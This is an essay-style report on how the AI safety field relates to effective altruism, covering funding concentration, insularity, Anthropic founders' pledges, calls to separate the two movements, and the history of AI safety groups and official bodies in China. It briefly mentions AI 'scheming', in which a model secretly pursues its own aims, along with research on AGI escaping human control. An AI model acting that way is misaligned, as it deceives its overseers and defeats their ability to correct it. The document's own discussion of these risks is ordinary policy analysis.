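Transformer's article on the field's insularity warns that AI safety funders and researchers may mistake groupthink for truth, because they often live in the same few cities, share offices and date one another. Some safety researchers share this concern. Between January 2024 and the article's publication, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI. A small circle of donors close to effective altruism also pays for much of MATS and ARENA, programmes that train new alignment researchers.

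Effective altruists have noticed their dependence on one funder, Open Philanthropy. In 2023, people working to build the movement rated how much their organisations ended up deferring to it when setting priorities, and the average was 4.4 on a scale from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference). Some deference to a funder is natural, but it means that a mistake by one group of grantmakers could spread to many organisations.

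Interpretability may be an example. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore their conferences and rediscover existing methods. Google DeepMind has pulled back from some interpretability work. In Silva's sample, interpretability accounted for 35 percent of safety papers, more than any other topic. If Hendrycks is right, the field has misdirected much of its effort. But many researchers could also have chosen interpretability because it is promising.

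The network can also affect how people interpret their results. Transformer quotes a paper that compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI model secretly pursues its own aims, with ape language research from fifty years ago, in which confirmation bias misled well-meaning scientists. The paper warns that a close-knit group that already expects AI to turn on people could over-interpret what it sees in the same way.

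It's hard to measure a field's opinions when people in the same network choose whom to ask. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a meeting for leaders in existential risk estimated when there would be an even chance of AI that could do over 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Half of their answers fell between 2031 and 2036. In a 2023 survey of a much larger group of published AI researchers, the middle half of the estimates for full automation ran from about 2045 to after 2120. The gap may not be due to groupthink, since the questions differed and AI improved a lot between the surveys. But one critic complained that the organisers of the 2026 meeting had invited people who shared an outlook, given them memos by its leading proponents, and then reported that the field's leaders agreed. The reply was that many attendees had probably thought about the questions long before the meeting.

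People in the field defend the closeness as a way to save time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. If dangerous systems may arrive within a few years, a researcher has good reason to post a result at once and hire somebody she already knows. The defence is weaker when quickly published research turns out to be wrong, since many people may build on it before anyone outside the circle reads it.

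AI ethics researchers are almost as insular as AI safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller found that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety specialists, and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' collaborations were within their own field. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two fields. A funder who wanted to reduce the separation could start by paying for more joint projects, for example on interpretability and transparency, since research on both tries to explain why a system gave a particular answer.

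### Closeness to AI companies

Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists are now too closely linked to AI companies and too willing to let machines inherit the future. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead. The second objection concerns values as well as money, because an effective altruist with no financial interest in AI might still think a conscious machine's welfare mattered as much as a person's. Such a person might be less alarmed than most people by a future that belonged to machines.

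The Economist argues, in the leader that the Hindustan Times also ran, that effective altruists probably accelerated AI by helping to start OpenAI and Anthropic, because more companies meant more competition. They had helped because they thought people who understood the dangers should control AI. From the left, The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that the philosophy can give very rich people moral permission to seek more wealth and power, though it concedes that this isn't true of every believer.

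The amount of money involved has grown. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Forbes estimated that each founder held about 1.8 percent of the company. At the $380 billion valuation of February 2026, the seven pledges would have been worth $37.8 billion, almost ten times the total that Coefficient Giving had given away.

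The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026. If the founders still held the same percentages, their pledges would come to about $176 billion. The real figure is probably lower, because the company has issued new shares since February, which will have reduced the founders' percentages. Even half of $176 billion would be more than twenty times what Coefficient Giving had distributed by then.

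Nobody outside the company knows where this money will go. The publication Transformer expects effective altruism to have a large influence on it, for some good reasons. Dario Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Another founder, Ben Mann, wrote a 2019 post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Almost 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. Donors can get advice from Coefficient Giving, which seeks people looking to give over $250,000 a year, or from smaller advisers such as Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation.

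Transformer predicts that little of the money will reach organisations such as PauseAI and MIRI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. A funder that thinks protests don't work could also turn PauseAI down, so the refusal alone doesn't prove her right. A better test will be whether donors from Anthropic support any serious effort to restrict the company.

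A donor can have a conflict of interest even if she is sincere. Suppose she owns $10 billion of Anthropic shares and has promised 80 percent of it to AI safety. A law that halved the company's value would cost safety research $4 billion and cost her $1 billion. She might sincerely conclude that the law would do more harm than good, but her reasoning would be very hard to distinguish from self-interest. She could avoid this conflict by selling the shares early, but Transformer reported that would-be buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell, apparently because many employees think the company will be worth more.

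The conflict of interest also affects Anthropic's outside reviewers. The company's revised safety policy requires that they have no financial interest in it. Karnofsky, who led the revision, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do the reviews. METR refuses donations from employees of AI companies, but some nonprofits can't afford to refuse them.

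Effective altruists have a fair answer to some of this. Safety researchers inside a company can test its newest models and argue with its executives, which outsiders rarely can. Ties to the industry also haven't silenced everyone. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon's criticism while working at Anthropic, and Transformer printed Elmore's accusation against Coefficient Giving, its main funder. Williams's claim that people with ties to the industry can't stop it is harder to answer, because a donor or employee risks much less by voicing a criticism than by supporting a law that would shrink the business.

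### The case for separate fields

Barnes (2023), in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, proposed that effective altruism and AI safety grow into new areas instead of into each other. AI safety would expand among people who work on AI and machine learning, while effective altruism would expand in its other causes and as a movement in its own right. Barnes hoped effective altruism would end up with the same relation to AI safety as it already has to global health and animal welfare, but called these thoughts very uncertain and rough.

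The replies to *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* explain how far AI safety was from that position. Effective altruists spent about $400 million on global health and development in 2021, perhaps half a percent of the total, while the world spent nearly $70 billion on aid for health alone. Someone who tires of effective altruism can therefore keep working on malaria almost anywhere, but AI safety developed within the movement, so people who left had fewer other places to work on it.

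Separating AI safety from effective altruism might help both. One commenter had met somebody who did an AI safety fellowship without realising that effective altruism conferences discussed the subject. People like that may get involved sooner if the field has its own name and events. Others worried about effective altruism itself. Before applying to a Boston conference, a commenter who works on global health asked the organisers whether it would be worthwhile, and they estimated that about 10 percent of attendees would share that focus. If the share falls much further, the people who know most about poverty may stop coming, and the movement would find it harder to compare causes fairly.

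The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has made AI its focus, but its web team still teaches effective altruist ideas and encourages readers to join the movement. The argument for this is that nobody yet knows which projects will make AI safer, so the field needs people who keep asking what does the most good and switch projects when the answer changes. People working on AI can also gain a lot of money and political power, and a community that praises its members for acting well may help them resist these temptations. A new movement designed for AI might do this better, but it would take a long time to build and could easily fail.

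The point about flexibility is more convincing than the one about altruism. Bankman-Fried belonged to a community that praised altruism, and he still stole from his customers. Flexible people are plainly useful in a young field, though other groups could teach the same habits under another name.

Some effective altruists think their colleagues have already separated too much. People who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety, and a few disparage the movement. The critics fear that these people will forget why they took up the work. An organisation might play down extinction to gain influence, hire people who don't share the concern, and end up with influence but no interest in using it to prevent extinction. Disparaging the movement may also be futile, since anyone who looks into a safety organisation's history can find its connection to effective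 altruism.

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill argues that effective altruism should help the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence, rather than fade away or return to its older causes. He wants the movement to take up neglected questions such as the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of power among a few people. Effective altruists would leave more of the established safety research to others but stay closely involved with AI.

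Only small surveys have asked people in the field about separation. In 2023, staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism and other organisers wrote to 54 AI safety experts at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and Rethink Priorities, and 19 answered. A majority agreed that most organisations with an effective altruist brand should drop it if they want to contribute to AI safety. A majority also wanted separate student groups for the two subjects at the top 20 universities. Most thought that contact with effective altruism improved people's safety work, for example by teaching them to take risks seriously and set sensible priorities, but they also saw drawbacks, including a cultish reputation and a tendency towards abstract research. Thirteen described how safety researchers outside the movement viewed it, and their answers split evenly between favourable and unfavourable, with several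 neutral.

A companion survey of 41 people who work on building the movement gave similar results. Respondents rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 7. The average was 5.7 for the statement that AI safety should include many more people who aren't interested in effective altruism, and 5.4 for the statement that most outreach about AI safety should leave out the movement's ideas. Both groups consisted largely of people whom the movement's central organisations already knew, so they probably didn't include researchers who dislike the movement. They also answered before the Trump administration's campaign, which may have made the effective altruism label more damaging to keep.

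### What has already changed

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to Transformer, it had begun to work with more donors and wanted to distinguish itself from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. It had raised more than $300 million from other donors for global health and wellbeing in a few years. Outside donors can now join its separate funds for causes such as AI safety and animal welfare. The new name may weaken the association with effective altruism among people who don't look into the organization, though that wasn't the reason given. Moskovitz is still the largest funder, so the financial tie remains. New donors could weaken that tie, but perhaps not if most of them come from Anthropic.

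The field's growth has probably weakened its ties to effective altruism more than any change of name. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that AI safety had 400 full-time-equivalent workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that the subject was a "super, super hot topic" and that universities had no shortage of students. In Silva's sample, 97 percent of safety papers appeared at mainstream conferences on machine learning and language. Governments now also help fund the research, for instance through Britain's Alignment Project, which companies and philanthropists also support.

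A student can therefore find a supervisor, publish a paper and take a government job without joining an effective altruism group. This weakens the personal ties between AI safety and effective altruism, as well as the financial ties where the state funds the work. The shared arguments also matter less, because someone who joins the field after reading about AI agents breaking into companies doesn't need a view about future generations.

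The new institutions still draw on the old network. When Transformer wrote about the field's insularity, Paul Christiano was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Donors close to effective altruism also support much of the academic training. Public funding makes researchers less dependent on these donors, but it doesn't quickly produce a separate group of experienced people.

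The Amodeis' distancing from effective altruism affects only the reputational tie. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days who now keeps away from it. He may be sincere, since a person can pledge to give away a tenth of his income without accepting everything effective altruists believe. But someone who hears the denial before learning about the pledge, the brother-in-law and the conference may well suspect that Anthropic has something to hide.

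Nobody seems to have measured how much such denials reduce trust. But most of the experts who answered the 2023 survey wanted organisations to drop the brand while valuing the movement's influence on the work, which is a risky combination. An organisation can honestly drop the brand and keep the influence if it continues to publish who funds it and where its leaders used to work. Transformer discloses in its articles about Coefficient Giving that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so readers can decide how far to trust the coverage. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that he too would rather open up than retreat, because people have become curious about the movement.

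## China: the early groups linked to effective altruism

Several of the first people who tried to build an AI safety field in China came to it through effective altruism. EA reached Hong Kong in 2015, after a student, Brian Tse, heard of it on an exchange at Harvard and started a group at home with six friends. A year later they ran the movement's first EAGx conference in Asia. According to EA Hong Kong's own history, most members were university students, and until about 2022 few were local Hong Kongers. Committed members often took well-paid jobs so they could donate, or left to work for EA organisations overseas.

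The network on the mainland was sparser. *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, published by 80,000 Hours, mentions a WeChat group of around 100 Chinese speakers and meetups in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong and Taipei. Giving Compass credits the article to Tse and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. Todd and Tse knew of no Chinese organisation that worked explicitly on long-term AI safety. They wanted at least ten effective altruists to become experts on China within a few years, including four who specialised in AI, mostly to advise Western organisations.

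By late 2023 EA Hong Kong had more than 200 people on its Slack channel, and 107 had taken its introductory course since 2020. The movement's Infrastructure Fund paid two part-time organisers. These figures come from *State of the East and Southeast Asian EAcosystem*, a list compiled by organisers in the region. It also names two researchers at the University of Hong Kong with fellowships from the Center for AI Safety. The only entry with a Chinese flag is the China Global Priorities Group, whose location is given as "remote". Some groups asked to be left out, so the mainland may have had more activity than the list shows.

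### Todd's case against translation

In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018), Todd argued against promoting the movement in Chinese. He spoke basic conversational Chinese and had lived in China for almost a year. He worried mainly about what he called lock-in, because articles and websites stay online and first impressions are hard to change. Many people in Britain and the United States still thought 80,000 Hours mainly told graduates to earn money and donate it, even though its staff had repeatedly denied this. In China a mistake could do more damage, because the government might censor the material or blacklist the organisation.

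Translation was also difficult. The first Chinese name for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, used a word for altruism that implied great self-sacrifice. The name sounded foreign, and also like a political ideology, because it ends in the same suffix as the Chinese words for Marxism and capitalism. One translation of "existential risk", 生存危机, differs by a single character from 生化危机, the Chinese title of the video game Resident Evil. Many of the English texts urged readers to give to charities in Africa, but few people in China donate abroad.

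Todd wanted people to create a local movement instead, and to ask what MacAskill would have written if he were Chinese. A Chinese author might quote Mozi, who taught concern for all people around 400 BC, rather than Singer. Todd advised organisers to talk to people one at a time until they had a community of about a hundred, test written materials on that community, and only then publish.

One commenter replied that this was mostly an argument against publicity. Leaders of small groups wanted translated texts for their own members, who otherwise had to struggle through them in English or not read them at all. But an organiser from the German-speaking countries agreed with Todd. After the German editions of MacAskill's and Singer's books came out, the group there could not dispel the idea that EA meant donating to charity, and newspapers kept bringing up Singer's views on infanticide.

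Effective altruists seem to have taken Todd's advice. In *Question about contacting EAs in China* (2023), someone looking for chapters in China could not find any listed, and a commenter said that Todd's caution had delayed most translation for many years. The movement's small size in China is poor evidence that Chinese people heard its ideas and rejected them, because for years its own members mostly avoided spreading them there.

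In August 2022 a forum user, jskatt, argued in *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?* that translators should start with courses on alignment rather than general texts on effective altruism (EA). A reader who starts with the general texts has to be persuaded to do good, then to accept EA, then to care about alignment, and may still find no course to take. Jskatt argued that people can see why alignment matters without first accepting EA, because they need only understand why AI might be extremely dangerous and might come soon.

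An analyst at Tse's organisation, Concordia, replied that the group had just finished China's first lecture series on AI alignment and had translated several alignment texts to advertise it. The speakers included Paul Christiano and Max Tegmark. Chinese readers could already buy Russell's *Human Compatible* and Ord's *The Precipice*. Funders did not always separate AI safety from effective altruism. That same month, Open Philanthropy began looking for translators. *Update to Open Philanthropy's Translation Program* lists AI safety, effective altruism, longtermism and rationality together as topics the funder wanted more people to read about.

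### Concordia AI

Concordia AI, in Chinese 安远AI (Anyuan AI), is the most important organisation to come out of this early network. *AI Safety in China #1*, the first issue of its newsletter, described it in 2023 as a Beijing-based social enterprise that gives expert advice, supports AI safety communities in China and promotes international cooperation. The issue said that Concordia AI was independent and that no government or political group funded it, without naming any donors or mentioning effective altruism. This doesn't rule out consulting fees or grants from a foundation linked to effective altruism.

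Tse described Concordia's origins in an October 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in an episode titled *Chinese AI*. He began working on AI about ten years earlier, at Tsinghua University and a company making hardware for deep learning. The excitement over AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, got him interested in how people should govern such systems. He became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford, and around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release its early language model GPT-2. Back in Beijing, he helped the Beijing Academy of AI write a set of ethical principles and founded Concordia around that time.

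Tse left EA Hong Kong out of this account. SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025) doesn't mention it either, though it includes his earlier job as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan. Short biographies omit a lot, and a decade-old student society is easy to cut. Tse may also have judged that the connection would not help him in Beijing. The omissions aren't enough to establish his motives, and the connection is hardly hidden, since EA Hong Kong names him as its founder.

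Concordia's people clearly link it to effective altruism. Kwan Yee Ng, who leads its international projects, was a research fellow at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, according to the Bush China Foundation's *Kwan Yee Ng*. She then worked at Peking University with Wang Jisi, a well-known scholar of international relations. She and Tse had both spent time in institutions close to effective altruism and in Chinese ones, which few people in either place had done.

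Concordia soon had access to prominent people. In June 2023 it co-hosted a day of talks on AI safety at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference, where Sam Altman, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Chinese Turing Award winner Andrew Yao spoke. GovAI's *Brian Tse* lists Tse as an adviser to the World AI Conference in Shanghai and as an AI expert at a think tank belonging to the China Association for Science and Technology. The index of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter records that Xi Jinping attended the Shanghai conference for the first time in July 2026, and that Concordia held its own forum there. Tse's student group hasn't kept him out of these bodies, whether or not their organisers know about it.

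### Lao Mein's argument

In April and May 2023, a writer in China posting as Lao Mein published two LessWrong posts arguing that AI safety there should drop effective altruism. Lao Mein had looked through the Chinese EA, rationalist and AI safety forums and found mostly expatriates and people living outside China, who wrote in English and repeated Western ideas. The first post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, describes Concordia as the only significant group and says it does only field-building. One other group did technical alignment work, which its founder was paying for himself because he couldn't navigate the Western grant system.

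The second post, *AI Safety in China*, calls EA "a toxic brand in China" and blames the idea of altruism itself. Lao Mein had heard Chinese people describe an American's wish to go to college to change the world as childishly naive. When a commenter asked whether people in China really object to doing good, Lao Mein answered that they hold volunteering in contempt because they think people wouldn't give their time away if it were worth anything. Lao Mein added that donating looks naive to them too, because many remember managing perfectly well on much less money.

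Lao Mein didn't think AI risk had the same problem. Coworkers found the subject interesting and said they might change jobs if a company working on it paid a lot, then went back to their tasks. Lao Mein concluded that funders should hire people and pay them well. Those researchers would tell their friends, the field would gain prestige, and the government, which listens to leading experts, would eventually hear about the danger from Chinese scientists. Lao Mein also thought EA-linked employers put people off by wanting staff who would never work on making AI more capable.

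The plan would have been cheap to try. Lao Mein estimated that competent graduates earned about $30,000 a year and the best earned $100,000 or more. Salaries for ten competent graduates would have cost about $300,000 a year, one percent of what Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017.

Lao Mein stood to benefit from this advice, having said openly that the plan was to study more, then enter the field and ask for funding. That doesn't make the advice wrong, but the lack of evidence is a bigger problem. One reader complained that the first post had almost none, not even a link to a Chinese newspaper. The conversations with coworkers are useful, but they were with technology workers at small companies. Coworkers saying they would take a well-paid job in AI safety is also very weak evidence of whether they believe in the danger.

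Lao Mein estimated that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety, most of them expatriates and effective altruists, but said this was a guess. Concordia's first newsletter, a few months later, describes a laboratory at Peking University that had been releasing software since May for training language models more safely. It also describes researchers at Alibaba and Beijing Jiaotong University who had tested ten models for harmful answers. These people alone could easily have numbered more than 20. The guess is more plausible if it counts only people working on how to control superintelligent systems, the kind of AI safety that LessWrong's readers had in mind.

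### What others replied

The most informative reply to the first post came from a Chinese field-builder who had not lived in China since 2015. They agreed with some of the post, but they knew many young Chinese people who valued altruism and were trying to do good, and thought it unfair to write off people who had been at work for only a few years. *Sanlian Life Week*, a popular Chinese magazine, had recently published an interview with the field-builder about AI safety. The interview got over 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments, and a few readers got in touch to say they were interested in EA or AI safety.

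This is good evidence that a large audience in China would read about AI risk, as Lao Mein also believed. It is much weaker evidence about effective altruism, because the interview was about AI safety. The comments are also weak evidence, because WeChat has long let publishers choose which comments to display.

Another reader called parts of the second post "hysterical Orientalist" nonsense. The reader was objecting to Lao Mein's claim that the memory of the Century of Humiliation, when foreign powers dominated China, meant Beijing would accept no treaty that left it second in AI. The reader thought American export controls explained Chinese suspicion better than that memory did. The same objection applies, perhaps with more force, to statements about what Chinese people think of altruism. Lao Mein attributed a single psychology to 1.4 billion people in writing that EA would not fit the "round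 hole of Chinese psychology".

A commenter on the second post thought the lack of AI safety work in China was almost entirely due to language, and that a Chinese audience would be about as receptive as a Western one to a competent presentation. The experience of effective altruism groups elsewhere in Asia gives this some support. In late 2023 effective altruists in the Philippines, where English is widely spoken, had university groups, a conference and projects on several causes. Organisers in Indonesia, Japan and Vietnam all named language as an obstacle, and their groups were small. But Chinese machine learning researchers routinely read and publish in English, and several of the main books on AI risk had been translated. Language is therefore a better explanation for how few Chinese students found the EA Forum than for how few professors took up alignment.

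### Altruism and distrust

Some people who replied to Lao Mein offered a narrower explanation, that people in China distrust those who claim to be altruistic. One wrote that most Chinese families remember being duped by sophisticated people who claimed to be morally superior, but would have nothing against generous people who didn't seek status for it. Another mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, as a red flag.

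The narrower version fits what is known about Chinese charity much better. After the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, people across China gave tens of billions of yuan and huge numbers of volunteers travelled to the disaster area, which is hard to reconcile with a general contempt for volunteering. Three years later, a young woman who claimed a connection with the Red Cross showed off her luxury cars and handbags online, and donations to the Red Cross Society of China fell sharply. Donors who feel cheated by a charity may still care about strangers, and they might even welcome GiveWell's practice of checking where the money goes if somebody local did it.

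In a talk on effective altruism, Singer used the case of a two-year-old girl in China who was run over by a van in 2011. Passers-by ignored her as she lay in the street. A commenter under Lao Mein's first post thought that most people in China would sympathise with the passers-by, because someone who helps at an accident may be blamed for it. China's legislature responded to this fear of being sued in 2017, when it passed a rule protecting rescuers from liability.

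Impartial concern is also not a purely foreign idea, since Chinese philosophers were debating it more than two thousand years before Singer. Mozi taught it, and Mencius objected that it denies what a person owes to his own father. Mencius's side won, so appealing to Mozi may be less useful than Todd hoped.

All this makes "altruism" a bad word to use in the name of a Chinese organisation, but people who object to the word may not object to the work.

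### The law on foreign organisations

Chinese law is another reason for the movement's weakness. Since January 2017, foreign nonprofits that want an office in mainland China have had to register with the police and find an official Chinese body to sponsor them, and they may not raise money there. Western effective altruists had grown their movement by setting up charities, collecting donations and supporting student groups from offices in Oxford and California. Each of these steps was difficult or illegal for them in China, regardless of how people there felt about altruism. 80,000 Hours also warned that the government was wary of any outside group that tried to bring about change from below.

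Participants in a student group at NYU Shanghai liked the ideas of effective altruism well enough, but the group ran into trouble with the administration. A student started an eight-week course there in September 2022 and kept the movement's vocabulary out of the advertising. Of twelve participants in the last semester, eleven said they would definitely recommend the course, and about four took or tried out a pledge to give away part of their income. People who sign up for a course on doing good at a half-foreign university are not typical, however. The group never obtained official approval. One concern was foreign influence, because the group had links to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford. The group was also hurt by organisers leaving to study abroad, and it eventually closed.

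*Engaging international high school students in China into EA* (2024) proposes working in international schools, partly because the government watches them less closely than it watches university clubs.

Taiwan is a useful comparison because it shares a language and much of its culture with mainland China but not its laws. In 2017 it had an active effective altruism community with regular reading groups. The community faded as its leaders left to study or work abroad, and people began to revive it only in 2023. Legal pressure can't explain that decline, and there is no sign that the idea of altruism put members off. A group that depends on a few ambitious graduates can collapse in any country when they move away.

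The law also explains what happened to AI safety better than Lao Mein's theory does. It restricts foreign nonprofits, but it doesn't stop a Chinese professor or company from studying how to make a model safer. The field grew in institutions that had never needed effective altruism's permission or money. By 2025, according to Tse, Concordia had counted about 31 groups in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong that had published at least a few papers on AI safety.

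### Whether effective altruism held the field back

Effective altruism was a poor way to promote AI safety in mainland China. Todd thought its texts were unsuitable, Lao Mein thought its name was repellent, and Concordia introduces itself without mentioning it. The name, the language and the law are enough to explain this, without assuming that Chinese people particularly dislike generosity.

Lao Mein was also right that few people in China worked on controlling very advanced AI in early 2023, although the number was a guess and a broader definition of safety gives a larger one. Few people worked on this in most other countries at the time either.

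The claim that EA harmed AI safety in China is much harder to support. It would take evidence of researchers or officials who avoided the subject because of the movement. The closest evidence in the posts is the complaint about employers who wanted staff to promise not to work on AI capabilities, but Lao Mein doesn't mention anyone who turned down a job over it. Funders who expected effective altruists to build the field may have neglected Chinese engineers who only wanted a salary. That would have harmed the field through the funders' habits rather than EA's bad reputation.

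However, people who had come through EA arranged the first alignment lectures in China, translated the reading for them and brought Western and Chinese scientists together to speak at the same events. Some of this would have happened without them, but probably later. In 2023 EA had no listed chapter in mainland China and had published very little in Chinese, so few of the people important to AI safety there are likely to have known enough about the movement to think worse of anyone linked to it.

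## China: concern about AI risk among scientists and officials

Most of the Chinese scientists and officials who worry about advanced AI came to the subject without joining any group linked to effective altruism. But they read some of the same books as members of those groups, and from 2023 they met many of the same people.

### The Peking University paper of 2021

In June 2021, seven researchers at Peking University published a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most of the thinking that people do. Two of them were senior figures in Chinese AI. Huang Tiejun is chairman and former president of the Beijing Academy of AI, and Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy.

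*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) traced the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that people can't control. It proposed assessing an AGI system by its ability, motivation and behaviour. It also recommended strict limits on the system's basic values, international cooperation, and "motivation selection", which is Bostrom's term for choosing what a machine will want. The paper's 23 references include Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that Dario Amodei co-wrote.

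The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* strongly criticises the paper. It points out that Huang and his colleagues first call evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give a machine human values, then suggest that reinforcement learning could evaluate the results, and then decide that only a full emulation of the brain would work. A chapter of Bostrom's book reviews much the same options, so Huang and his colleagues may simply have been summarising him. If so, the paper would be weak as research, but it would be good evidence that some of its ideas came from Bostrom.

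The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the paper, which is about losing control of AGI, through a project on the safe and "independently controllable" development of AI. In Chinese policy, "independently controllable" usually means not dependent on foreign technology, so the project was partly about self-reliance.

In January 2015 Huang published an article arguing that nothing fundamental prevented people from building a "superbrain". He reasoned mainly from his own field, which tries to copy the workings of the brain in hardware. He was much more optimistic than Bostrom and hoped that humanity would merge into the superbrain's evolution, although he admitted that the superbrain might turn out to be a devil. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking for a six-month pause on the largest models. He has since said that people should build stronger shields rather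 than blunt a spear for being too sharp.

Other Chinese thinkers came to worry about AI in other ways. Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua University in 1978, worries about the unreliability of neural networks. In 2022 he said researchers had expected to lose control of machines only once the machines were as intelligent as people, but had already lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, so he has some commercial interest in saying this. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang wrote a long essay on the risks of superintelligence, which Jeffrey Ding translated in 2018 under the title *The Bostrom of China?*. Ding was then a graduate student at Bostrom's own institute in Oxford, so in this case ideas also spread from China to the West.

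### The extinction statement, Bletchley and the dialogues

Chinese scientists began to sign international warnings about AI in 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment based on dozens of interviews, describes how this changed the discussion in China. In May 2023, leading Chinese academics and businesspeople signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. One of them, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, later warned the UN Security Council about the same risk.

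In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI at Bletchley Park and invited China despite much criticism. China signed the summit's declaration, which recognised that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm. At the summit, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that study the risks of AI and test new models.

Scientists also met privately, in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The Turing Award winner Andrew Yao is one of the main conveners, along with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. At the first meeting, in October 2023, Chinese and Western scientists signed a statement calling for coordinated action to keep uncontrolled AI development from endangering humanity. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's State Council, signed two of the first three statements.

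The American nonprofit FAR AI helped to organise the first dialogue. Open Philanthropy has funded FAR AI, Russell's centre and the Center for AI Safety, so EA-linked money supported organisations behind both the dialogues and the extinction statement. A grant to an organiser doesn't prove that the money paid for a particular meeting, and it is even weaker evidence about the signatories. Yao, for example, had already won the highest prize in computer science and had his own institute at Tsinghua, so his reputation didn't depend on an invitation from an American group.

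Some experts in China's security establishment have cited the dialogues. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, experts at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, quoted Hinton and the statement from the Venice dialogue in a commentary on China's first AI safety framework. They called catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns". The commentary appeared in a journal overseen by a government cybersecurity body.

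### How CnAISDA was formed

After the Bletchley summit, some of the Chinese scientists and policy experts wanted China to have its own AI safety institute. The best known were Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now runs a security centre at Tsinghua. At the Beijing Academy of AI's conference in June 2024, Tegmark raised the idea of such an institute, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. The next month the Communist Party's Central Committee set the goal of a system for supervising AI safety. The committee didn't specify which risks it meant, and the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations.

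Several groups then competed to become China's AI safety institute. Institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites claimed to represent the national one. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025, during the Paris AI summit. It brought together eight existing organisations, including Tsinghua, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Scott Singer and colleagues think the network spared the government from choosing among the competing groups.

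The founders wanted a way to take part in international talks and to build common standards against catastrophe. In their launch document, they call for early warning of AI systems that pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese version translates "existential risk" as 生存性风险, which begins with the same word for survival as the translation Todd found awkward in 2018.

The government's motives were probably more mixed. It had set out its own Global AI Governance Initiative just before Bletchley, and a Chinese counterpart to the foreign institutes let it join discussions outside the United Nations. The Carnegie study concludes that official support came mainly from the wish to take part in these discussions, while the experts seemed truly worried. Yao, for example, said of AI at a 2024 conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

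In mid-2025, CnAISDA had little power of its own and couldn't make a Chinese company delay a model. It had no visible staff or budget, while the British institute had begun with £50 million a year and more than 100 people. CnAISDA didn't test models itself, although some of its members did. It mostly talked to foreigners. Its website was only in English, and its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

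### Company promises and official plans

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, endorsed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance that works with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The firms agreed to fund safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect their data and infrastructure, allow more outside oversight, and study the risks of AI agents and robots.

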